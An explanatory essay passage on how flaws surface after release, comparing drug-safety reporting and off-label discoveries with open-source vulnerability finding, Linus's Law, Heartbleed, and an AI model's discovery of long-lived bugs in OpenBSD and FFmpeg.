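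The UK's reporting rules affect the ratio too. Doctors should report every reaction to a new drug but only serious reactions to an old one. If they follow the guidance, mild complaints will make up more of the new drug's reports, so any one serious event will make up a smaller share. This is a good reason for the MHRA not to filter reports on black-triangle drugs by ratio.

### RotaShield and rofecoxib

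Reports work best when an illness is rare, easy to recognise and closely linked in time to the product. In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

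By early July 1999, after infants had received about 1.5 million doses, the US database for vaccine reports held 15 cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs that database with the FDA, recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

The 15 reported cases were no more than coincidence would produce. About 50 in every 100,000 US infants had intussusception each year, or roughly 1 in 100,000 each week, so among 1.5 million infants in the week after a dose, about 15 would have it anyway. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably well above 15. Most of the reported infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, as they would if the vaccine were the cause. The reports justified stopping the vaccine while researchers compared infants who had developed intussusception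 with those who had not. Those studies confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, caused a much more common illness, heart attacks. Many of its users were old enough to be at risk of one anyway. If a drug doubles a patient's yearly risk from 1% to 2%, a doctor with 100 patients on it will see about two heart attacks a year instead of one. Hardly any doctor would notice, and few would think of blaming a painkiller. Regulators could not expect many spontaneous reports in such a case, however many people the drug harmed.

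Evidence on rofecoxib came instead from trials. In a trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this claim. Researchers published an analysis of the available trial data in 2001, two years after the drug's approval, but it stayed on sale. Merck was meanwhile running a trial to see whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps from returning, with about 2,600 participants split evenly between the drug and a placebo. In that trial, 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

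*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) examines 20 serious reactions to one medical device and 15 drugs, including rofecoxib. Trial investigators found nine of the reactions, often while testing an approved drug for a new use at higher doses or for longer than in its original trials. Doctors found six from series of their own patients. The rest were found through registries, one case-control study and analyses of existing data.

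Regulators can miss even distinctive illnesses in their databases. Bennett and colleagues report that over several months the FDA had received reports of heart-valve damage from a pair of weight-loss drugs, fenfluramine and phentermine, and of bone death in the jaw from bisphosphonates, which protect bones. Staff had filed these among many other kinds of report on the same drugs and found them hard to interpret. Two cardiologists, one in Minnesota and one in North Dakota, each noticed valve cases and asked the manufacturer about them. Employees reportedly told both that the drugs were an unlikely cause. The two doctors then published their cases together. Dentists often misdiagnosed the jaw disease because nobody had yet described it.

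### How much goes unreported, and why

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, that share ranged from 82% to 98%.

Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, though not in every setting. In five of the ten general practice studies, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, it was 85%. These figures predate reporting by app, and the review recommended more research on the effects of internet reporting and direct reporting by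 patients, so today's rates may differ.

No standard factor can convert the number of reports into the number of cases, because the share of reactions that go unreported varies too much. Twenty reports stand for about 330 cases if 94% of reactions go unreported, about 110 if 82% do, and 1,000 if 98% do. The true number of cases could therefore vary ninefold even within the range that Hazell and Shakir found typical. Missing reports matter less for the PRR if the same proportion is missing for every drug and event, but publicity and the novelty of a drug make that unlikely.

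The reasons doctors give for not reporting side effects have changed little in decades. In 1976 the British physician William Inman described them as "seven deadly sins", and researchers still sort survey answers under his headings. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries. The table gives some of the reasons they found.

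| Reason for not reporting | Studies naming it (of 65) | Average share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what or how to report, or thinking only serious reactions count | 56 | 38% |
| Lack of time, interest or effort | 55 | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on sale are safe and their serious reactions already documented | 30 | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
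| Belief that no one can be sure the drug was the cause | 22 | 34% |
| No form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |

Most respondents therefore did not give the most frequent reasons in the left-hand column. Ignorance appears in 56 of the 65 studies, but on average fewer than four in ten respondents in those studies gave it as a reason. None of the studies described the people who did not answer the survey, and those people may well be less likely to fill in a reporting form too.

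Several of these reasons rest on a misunderstanding, since doctors are meant to report suspicions to the Yellow Card scheme even when they aren't sure. Training corrects this. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which workshops and lectures increased reporting, but the gains faded, so they recommend repeating the sessions. Six of the studies also mentioned the lack of any reply after a report, which a regulator could fix itself.

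Bennett and colleagues studied 20 drug reactions and found that the median time from approval to the first published report was 7.5 years. For a quarter of the reactions, it was 13 years or more. Of the 18 clinicians who published the reports, 11 described personal or professional repercussions. Five said company executives had threatened them, three faced lawsuits or threats of them, and one professor lost his post after his study appeared. An investigator who had linked phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient of cold and slimming remedies, to strokes told the FDA about it only by word of mouth. He had read his contract to mean that the company could sue if he wrote to the agency first. Five clinicians asked to present their findings at FDA advisory meetings, but the staff who organised the meetings declined.

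This sample is far from typical. Bennett and colleagues asked their own network for cases, then kept only products that had very large sales, had led to large payouts or many injured patients, and had been discussed for withdrawal by FDA advisers. The companies had billions of dollars at stake. A doctor who files a confidential report about a rash in a patient taking an old antibiotic has much less to fear, and fewer than a third of the studies in the 2023 review mentioned legal worries. But a doctor who suspects a best-selling drug may know what happened to others who raised concerns, and those drugs have the most patients at risk.

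### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance means searching records of a drug's use for effects instead of waiting for reports. The 2007 law behind the quarterly lists also ordered the FDA to build a system for this, with a target of 100 million patients by 2012. The agency began with a pilot in 2009 and launched the full Sentinel system in 2016.

Insurers and health organisations keep their patients' records on their own computers but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same program. They run it on their records and return totals, such as the number of people who started a drug and how many of them later went to hospital with a heart attack. The FDA can combine the totals without collecting everyone's medical history.

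The records show how many people took a drug, the denominator that spontaneous reports lack. They also include illnesses that no doctor connected with a drug, since a hospital bills for a heart attack whatever its cause. Suppose 200,000 people start drug A and 600 have a heart attack within a year, while 400 of 200,000 similar people on an older drug do. The rates are 0.3% and 0.2%, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 200 cases. Perhaps no doctor would have reported any of these heart attacks. With enough patients, a comparison like this could have revealed the heart attack risk of rofecoxib well before 2004.

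Knowing how many people take a drug can change how risky it looks, as it did with the blood thinner dabigatran. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, more than it was getting for warfarin, which had been the standard drug for decades. An analysis of the Sentinel pilot's records found that new users of dabigatran were not bleeding more often than new users of warfarin. Doctors were probably reporting bleeds on dabigatran but not those on warfarin, which were too familiar to mention.

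That analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients did, and found fewer bleeds in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut. Patients in such records are not assigned to a drug at random, so those taking one drug may be sicker than those taking the other. Analysts can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but not for differences missing from the records.

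Active surveillance also needs records that link the drugs patients take to their later illnesses. If patients buy a painkiller over the counter, their insurer has no record of it. If they change insurers after two years, an illness in the fifth year appears in records that don't include the drug. This makes harms that develop slowly, such as cancers, especially hard to find.

Finally, analysts have to settle their question before they look at the data. They choose the drug, the drug to compare it with, the diagnosis codes that count as the illness, and how many days after a dose to count it. Someone who instead compared a drug with its rivals on 1,000 illnesses, using the usual 5% threshold, would find about 50 apparent differences from chance alone. Stricter thresholds let analysts scan many illnesses at once, but they make small real effects harder to detect.

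RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine, shows how the two approaches work together. Because of RotaShield, Merck tested RotaTeq in a trial of about 70,000 infants before approval and found no increase in intussusception. A programme within the Sentinel pilot later examined records of about 1.3 million doses and estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, there would have been about half an extra case among the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial, so even a trial of that size could not have detected the increase. The analysts knew from the earlier reports on RotaShield which illness to look for and in which weeks.

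Ball and Dal Pan wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet fully assessed how best to use analyses of population records in drug safety work. They expected individual reports to remain an early warning system, especially for rare events.

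## Who finds new uses for drugs already on the market?

Schemes such as the Yellow Card collect reports of suspected harms, but doctors also notice unexpected benefits from drugs. A doctor who sees such a benefit may start prescribing the drug for an illness that its approval does not cover. These discoveries are medicine's closest counterpart to users finding an ability that an AI model's developer had not reported.

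Anaesthetists use propofol to put patients to sleep. They also inject morphine near the spinal cord to relieve pain, but this often causes severe itching. One patient with this itching happened to receive a dose of propofol too small to cause sleep, and the itching stopped at once. The doctors tried this on other patients, saw the same result and published it in 1992. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong (2017), in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*, report that hospitals across the United States now commonly use propofol this way.

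### Counting the discoverers

DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel (2006), in *The Major Role of Clinicians in the Discovery of Off-Label Drug Therapies*, measured how often practising doctors discover new uses for drugs. They took 29 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1998 and searched a drug reference database, patents, and medical articles published from January 1999 to December 2003. They found 143 new uses, or about five per drug. The uses were unevenly spread, and a 2005 working paper by DeMonaco and colleagues, based on nearly the same count, found new uses for 22 of the 29 drugs.

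The researchers then traced the first report of each use and sent its authors an electronic survey asking whether the idea had been theirs. If it had, the researchers used the article and the survey answers to classify the discovery. A "field discovery" came from clinical practice, independently of research at drug companies and universities. A "central discovery" was made by company or university researchers, or with their involvement. Of the 143 discoveries, 82 (57%) were field discoveries by practising clinicians. Discoveries that doctors made with university researchers counted as central, so practising doctors may have had a part in more than 57%.

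DeMonaco and colleagues argue that the many clinicians who prescribe a drug are likely to find more new uses for it than the few researchers who ran its trials. Small trials miss rare benefits just as they miss rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a second illness that the drug also relieved, a trial programme of 1,800 people would include about two such patients, or none if it excluded people with other illnesses.

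The 57% comes from drugs approved in a single year. If the 143 uses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 49% to 65%, but many of the uses belong to the same drug, so the true interval is wider. The five-year window probably favours clinicians, because a doctor can write up a few patients in months, while a company may need years to plan, run and publish a trial.

The study also counted published uses, whether or not they worked. If half of the 61 central discoveries were effective but only a quarter of the 82 field discoveries were, clinicians would have found about 40% of the effective uses. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the study shows who suggests new uses but not who finds the effective ones.

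### Why a good find may stay in one clinic

Many doctors who think they have found a new use for a drug never publish it. In May 2014 von Hippel and colleagues put a short survey on Sermo, a website for US physicians. Of the 1,008 doctors who started it, 382 said they had found a valuable off-label use that was new as far as they knew, and 309 of those completed the survey. Of the 309, 78% had not presented their discovery at a local hospital meeting, reported it at a regional or national conference, or described it in a journal article. Two-thirds had told local colleagues, but this had no measurable effect on how far the discovery spread.

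Von Hippel and colleagues explain this as a market failure. A doctor who finds a new use can help her own patients straight away, but she gains nothing more when other doctors' patients benefit. Spreading the news takes unpaid time, an average of 183 hours for the doctors who had published, though that figure comes from only about 15 people. The drug's manufacturer would gain from extra sales, but US rules forbid it to advertise a use the FDA has not approved, and the trials needed for approval rarely pay for themselves.

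The survey did not find that doctors put more effort into spreading their most valuable finds, as they would if they took the benefit to strangers into account. On average, they reported 0.27 of the four activities for finds they considered minor, 0.24 for moderate ones and 0.33 for major ones, and chance could explain the differences. Yet effort seemed to help, since each extra activity for a major find went with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the chance that "many" or "nearly all" other clinicians had taken up the use. Only 48% of the major finds had spread that far.

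The doctors rated the value of their own finds and estimated how many colleagues had adopted them, and those with a discovery to report were probably more likely to answer. We therefore can't tell from the survey how common real discoveries are. The doctors' reasons for holding back also complicate the explanation. The most common reason, given by 47%, was wanting more evidence first. This may be sensible caution, which benefits patients when the find is a mistake.

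Von Hippel and colleagues suggest making it easier to share discoveries. Of the doctors surveyed, 71% said they would fill in a 30-minute form on an online community for physicians, while 27% said they would write for a section of an existing journal. But a short form would also make it just as easy to share mistaken discoveries.

### How much evidence supports off-label use

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a national survey to identify which illnesses US doctors treated with 160 common drugs in 2001. They labelled each use as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or none. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 adults using electronic records from primary care clinics in Quebec. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025),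 in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, counted the off-label uses that a drug reference database lists for medicines the WHO considers essential.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Off-label share | Off-label uses without strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues | Uses of 160 drugs, United States, 2001 | 21% | 73% |
| Eguale and colleagues | 151,305 new prescriptions, Quebec, 2005–2009 | 11.8% | 80.9% |
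| Kateel and colleagues | Listed uses of 486 medicines, 2025 | 60% of medicines had at least one | 89% |

By these figures, about 15% of all use in the American study was off-label with little or no scientific support (21% × 73%). In Quebec, nearly 10% of prescriptions were off-label without strong evidence. The last row is not directly comparable because it counts each listed use once, however often doctors prescribe it, and because "strong" there means the database's top grade, which requires well-conducted trials or overwhelming historical data. Another 30% of the uses had moderate evidence, and clinical guidelines included 64% of them.

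Other estimates vary more widely. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* cites hospital studies in which the share without sufficient evidence ranged from about 2.5% to 62%. Off-label use also includes much that isn't discovery, such as giving an adult drug to a child or changing the dose. In one hospital's records, 67.9% of off-label uses were for an unapproved illness, and some of those also departed from the approved dose or age. Even new uses tend to be similar to the approved ones, since most of those that Kateel and colleagues counted treat the same body system or type of disease.

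A use without strong evidence may still work, according to *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006), Dartmouth Medical School's press release on the American study. The release adds that it is unclear how unsupported uses become established. They often become established early. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a study in which off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval, too soon for anyone to have planned and finished a large trial of the new use. Trazodone, an antidepressant, has been sold in the US since the early 1980s, and at least 85% of its prescriptions there are off-label, but the value of those uses is still uncertain.

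This uncertainty can harm patients. In Quebec, off-label prescriptions without strong evidence had 1.54 times the adverse event rate of approved uses, after researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For off-label prescriptions with strong evidence, the ratio was 1.10. That difference could be due to chance, but the data were also compatible with an increase of up to 38%. Doctors often try an unproven use when approved treatments have failed, so sicker patients could account for some of the excess despite the adjustment.

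### A use that held up and one that did not

In the 1980s, a patient receiving botulinum toxin (Botox) for a medical problem noticed that it also smoothed her face. Her doctors studied the effect and published their results in 1992. They worked with a pharmaceutical company, which ran clinical trials, and the FDA approved the drug for frown lines in 2002. Von Hippel and colleagues describe this route as rare, since few new uses are likely to generate enough sales to pay for the trials.

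The FDA approved the epilepsy drug tiagabine as an addition to other medicines for partial seizures, which begin in one area of the brain. Doctors soon began to prescribe it for other conditions, including anxiety. According to *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use*, off-label use rose from 20% of the drug's use in 1998 to 94% in 2004. But the drug could cause seizures. Kateel and colleagues cite at least 31 cases of new seizures in people without epilepsy. The original trials did little to rule out this risk because they had tested the drug in people who already had seizures. When researchers compared tiagabine with a placebo in people with generalised anxiety disorder, it did no better on the main measure of anxiety.

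Other off-label uses have done harm. Healio (2015), a medical news site, quotes a commentary that lists quinine, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood platelets, and the clotting agent recombinant factor VIIa, which can cause unwanted clots.

### Suggesting a use and proving it

The record suggests that users are good at proposing new uses for drugs but poor at proving them. Part of the reason is that doctors see only their own patients, and how much they can learn from them depends on the illness. Frown lines hardly change from one month to the next, so a doctor who sees them fade within days of an injection has good reason to credit the drug. Propofol relieved itching at once, which also made its effect easy to recognise. But anxiety rises and falls without treatment, and people often seek help when it is at its worst, so many would improve in the following weeks whatever they took.

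Suppose that 40% of patients with some illness improve within a month whether or not they are treated. If 1,000 doctors each give a useless drug to ten such patients, about 166 of the doctors will see six or more improve, and about 12 will see eight or more. These doctors are the most likely to tell colleagues or write an article, because the others have little to report. Their colleagues could then read a dozen sincere reports that a useless drug works.

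A controlled trial removes this problem by comparing the drug with a placebo over the same period. Under the formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 170 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raised the share who improve from 40% to 55%. Few doctors have 340 patients with the same illness, and fewer could give half of them a placebo and publish the result whatever it was.

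Somebody therefore has to pay for the trial, and a company has less reason to do so once its exclusive right to sell the drug runs out. Competitors can then sell cheaper copies, which doctors can prescribe for the new use too, so the company pays for the whole trial but shares the extra sales. ITIF's *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2026), a think tank's summary of an economic study, reports that firms rarely pursue new uses after that point, even though scientifically viable ones remain. It cites the study's estimate that stronger incentives would have produced roughly 200 to 800 additional uses for existing drugs.

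Demand for a new use of a drug can grow before large trials have tested it. Disulfiram is an inexpensive drug for alcohol dependence that researchers have also studied for other illnesses, including cancers and infections. *Off-label and repurposed use of disulfiram beyond alcohol dependence*, a 2026 review, finds that the drug's low price gives companies little reason to fund large trials, while interest on social media pushes people towards it before those trials exist. Disulfiram has a long, well-documented safety record in alcohol dependence, but patients in studies of the new uses have often tolerated it poorly.

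## Do many users and readers find the flaws in software?

Programmers have had better reason than doctors to hope that many outsiders will find flaws the makers missed, because someone who finds a bug can usually reproduce it.

The best-known statement of that hope comes from Eric Raymond, an American programmer who wrote in the late 1990s about Linux, an operating system that volunteers built over the internet. Linux is open source, meaning anyone may read and change its code. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, released new versions often, in 1991 sometimes more than one a day, so that users could test them and send back corrections. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond concluded from this that if enough people test a program and help to develop it, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He shortened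 this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's Law. The short version, which people usually quote, replaces "almost every" with "all" and omits "quickly".

### From users to reports

Raymond gives two reasons why it helps to have more people looking for bugs. They work mostly on their own and need to talk only to the project's coordinator, so a project can add more of them without much extra management. Each new person also uses the program differently and has different skills, so a bug that baffles everyone else is more likely to be easy for them.

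He also argues that a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if the law were false. This argument is weaker, because Linux could run for months without a crash and still contain many bugs that ordinary use never triggers, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla reports the common view that vulnerabilities are harder to find than other bugs because an ordinary bug interrupts somebody's work, while a vulnerability often does nothing until someone deliberately gives the program an unusual input. People therefore mostly find vulnerabilities by reading the code or probing it on purpose, and a program's makers may not learn about them from its users, even if it has millions of satisfied ones.

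Far fewer people also look for flaws than could. Suppose a program has a million users and one in 1,000 of them opens the source code. One in 50 of those people reads the file that contains the flaw, and one in ten of those readers knows enough to recognise it. Half of those who could recognise the flaw notice it, and half of those who notice it report it. On these invented figures, the expected number of reports is 0.5, and the chance that anyone reports the flaw is about 39%. Doubling either the number of users or the share of readers who know what to look for would raise the chance to 63%. Some people who find flaws don't report them, which is one reason some companies pay for reports.

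Raymond wrote that his contributors were people interested enough to use the software, study how it worked and attempt a repair, rather than a random sample. Torvalds corrected an early version of the rule, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

### Why testing pays off so slowly

If a program had only one bug, testing would soon remove it. Suppose the bug appears in a fraction *E* of random tests and the programmers fix it the first time they see it. The chance that it survives *t* tests is then about e^(−*Et*), which falls quickly once *t* is larger than 1/*E*.

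Large programs improve much more slowly. Adams, who reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, found that after *t* tests, the chance of a failure on the next one fell only in proportion to 1/*t*. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explained why in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, and Bishop and Bloomfield independently reached a similar result.

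The explanation depends on how widely the bugs differ. Adams's data showed that, among the rarer bugs, each tenfold range of frequency held roughly the same number. There were about as many bugs that appeared once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as there were bugs that appeared once in 10,000 to 100,000. In symbols, the number of bugs with a frequency close to *ε* is proportional to *k*/*ε*, where *k* is a constant for the program. Each of these bugs causes failures at the rate *ε* if it is still there, and the chance that it is still there is e^(−*εt*). Adding up the contributions of all the bugs gives

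failure rate = ∫ *ε* × (*k*/*ε*) × e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *k* ∫ e^(−*εt*) d*ε* ≈ *k*/*t*

After *t* tests, programmers have removed most of the bugs that appear more often than once in *t* tests, and much rarer bugs hardly ever cause a failure. The remaining failures therefore come mostly from bugs that appear about once in *t* tests. As testing continues, rarer bugs become the main cause of failures.

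The table compares a program whose single bug appears in one test in 1,000 with a large program for which *k* is 10.

| Tests so far | Chance that the next test fails, one bug | Chance that the next test fails, large program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

Making the large program ten times as reliable takes ten times as much testing. Each tenfold increase in testing removes the same number of bugs, about 2.3*k*, or 23 here. If the first 23 took a week to find, the next 23 would take ten weeks and the 23 after that nearly two years. This agrees with a common engineering rule that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

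Brady and colleagues assume that the program is large, that the tests are random and that the programmers fix every bug they see, though their result changes little if a fix sometimes fails. Real tests aren't random, because testers concentrate on the features they know or expect customers to use. If a team runs all its tests on one tenth of a program, that tenth improves as if the team had run ten times as many tests on the whole program, and the rest doesn't improve. The team can then learn almost nothing from its own failure rate about how the program will behave for customers who use it differently. Brady and colleagues write that a new tester who takes over a tested program often finds several important bugs quite quickly.

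This gives Raymond's argument about variety a mathematical basis. A thousand users who do the same things add to *t*, so each extra user helps less. A user who does something new reaches a part of the program for which *t* is still close to zero.

### Finding one flaw or finding them all

An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a program's defenders have to find whichever one the attacker will use. According to Rescorla's summary, Ross Anderson, one of the three researchers behind the *k*/*t* result, used reliability models to argue that having many rare vulnerabilities therefore favours the attacker.

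If a program has 100,000 vulnerabilities and each takes an average of 100 million hours of searching to find, an attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours, a thousand times as long, will find about 1,000, or 1% of the total. The chance that the attacker's vulnerability is among them is about 1%. The defender would need to search for about 69 million hours to have an even chance of finding it.

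The example assumes that all the vulnerabilities are equally hard to find. If some are much easier to find than others, both sides will tend to find the easy ones first, so the defender's work will protect more than it does in the example.

Publishing the source code makes vulnerabilities easier to find for both sides, and under the *k*/*t* law the two effects cancel. Suppose access to the code makes everyone's search twice as efficient. The defenders then do the equivalent of 2*t* tests in the same time, so an attacker searching at the old speed would succeed at the rate *k*/(2*t*). But the attacker also searches twice as fast, which brings the rate back to *k*/*t*. Openness makes a program safer only if it brings in more searching by defenders than by attackers, or a different kind of searching, and the law guarantees neither.

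### Do the vulnerabilities run out?

If defenders keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities in old code, fewer should remain and new finds should become rarer. Rescorla doubted that this happens, which led him to question whether people should publish vulnerabilities at all.

Once a vulnerability is public, attackers use it against machines whose owners have not installed the patch, and many owners take months. Call the cost of those attacks *C*pub. If the finder keeps quiet, the vulnerability does harm only if someone hostile finds it too. That person's secret attacks add a cost *C*priv, and the public attacks follow when the secret gets out. If *p* is the probability that this happens, publishing reduces the expected cost only if

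*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If public attacks cost 100 and secret ones cost 20, *p* would have to be above 83%. In a program with a huge supply of vulnerabilities, two people will rarely find the same one, so *p* will be small. Rescorla added that automatic patching would lower *C*pub and make publication more attractive.

To see whether the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking, he took entries from a US government index and worked out when each flaw had entered the software. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even when he pooled the data in a way that exaggerated the decline, the fitted curve implied that finding half of all vulnerabilities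 would take nearly three years.

Rescorla concluded only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. His four systems had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each, and a slow decline is easy to miss in samples that small, just as rare harms are in small drug trials. He also had no independent measure of how hard people were searching.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) examined OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They used the project's record of every change to its code, which let them date each vulnerability more accurately than Rescorla could. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period. At least 61% of the lines in the final version were unchanged from the start, so the original code was not especially bad.

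Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how reliability improves, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of finds eventually falls roughly as 1/*t*, as the law of Brady and colleagues predicts. Using it, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the original vulnerabilities after seven and a half years.

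The decline could also mean that fewer people were looking, because vulnerability reports do not include how many people searched or for how long. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one, and also counted several flaws as one when an outside supplier fixed them in a single update. They acknowledge that this second choice may make the decline look steeper than it was.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities. They also studied nine years of the web browser Firefox, with 1,630 vulnerabilities. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in almost every release. New code did not become reliably safer, so the improvement came mainly from repairs to old code. Part of the fall is misleading because people have had little time to search the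 most recent releases.

Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD. But over each program's first nine years, Firefox's vulnerabilities lasted 549 days on average, compared with 1,227 for OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's larger community of developers, test versions and bug-tracking system may explain the faster repairs. This supports Raymond only weakly, because Firefox's nine years came more than a decade later, when people had better tools for finding vulnerabilities. More searching for vulnerabilities in Firefox could also explain part of its higher count.

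A broader study of open-source programs estimated how long vulnerabilities last before someone fixes them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (danakj, 2024), a post to a mailing list for the Chromium browser project, quotes the study's main results. The next table includes them alongside the others.

| Software | Typical time before a fix | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, vulnerabilities present in May 1998 | At least 2.6 years (median) | Ozment and Schechter |
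| OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | 1.3 years (median) | Shi and colleagues |
| Firefox, 2011–2020 | 0.8 years (median) | Shi and colleagues |
| Chromium | About 2 years (average) | Study quoted by danakj |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | About 7 years (average) | Study quoted by danakj |
| All the open-source programs in the study | About 4 years (average) | Study quoted by danakj |

The figures differ partly because researchers date vulnerabilities differently. Shi and colleagues dated each one from the most recent change to the lines that the patch altered, which tends to make its lifetime look short. A few very old vulnerabilities also raise the average well above the median. With any method, the data include only vulnerabilities that somebody found.

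Lifetimes in the broader study rose over the years for Chromium and Linux and stayed level or fell slightly for Firefox. A rise can be a good sign, because it can mean that searchers are clearing out the oldest flaws. The researchers found no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities.

### Heartbleed

The usual counterexample to Linus's Law is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 failed to check the stated length of one kind of incoming message. Anyone could send a server a message with a false length and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might contain passwords or the site's secret key. The attack usually left no trace in the server's ordinary logs.

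The code was public, and a second developer had reviewed the change before the project accepted it. The public learned of the flaw two years later, in April 2014, after a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently. By one estimate, about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

Having many users did little to expose the flaw in OpenSSL, because every ordinary connection worked normally. Few people read the code closely. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its users included large companies that could easily have paid for a review, but each could assume that somebody else had done one.

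A defender of Raymond can reply that too few people read the code containing Heartbleed, so his condition was never met. This fits his wording, but if a flaw that survives for years always means that too few people looked, no flaw can count against his law. To guide decisions, the law would have to specify how much skilled reading is enough, and Raymond did not specify this.

Two years was quick compared with the seven-year average for OpenSSL. If OpenSSL's vulnerabilities followed the roughly exponential pattern that the lifetimes study found across open-source software, about three-quarters would still be undiscovered after two years. Two teams found the same flaw independently at about the same time. This matters to Rescorla's argument because it shows that the chance of rediscovery is far from negligible for some vulnerabilities.

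### Two old bugs and a new kind of reader

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Two of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported were in open-source programs that people had examined for decades.

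One flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report finding it in a search of 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. If one run in 1,000 finds such a bug, a team that stops after 300 runs has about a 26% chance of finding it.

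The other bug was in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Several hundred runs, costing about $10,000, found it and several other important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical and think it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Those tests feed a program huge numbers of random files, and another five million runs of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

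Both bugs are now patched, so outsiders can check them. Most of Anthropic's other claims were harder to check in April. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model.

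The OpenBSD bug was in the code for almost the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for more than two decades of the record that Shi and colleagues compiled, but neither study could count it. Such long lifetimes are also less surprising than they seem. If vulnerabilities last four years on average and follow the exponential pattern, about one in 850 lasts at least 27 years, and widely used software has had many thousands of vulnerabilities.

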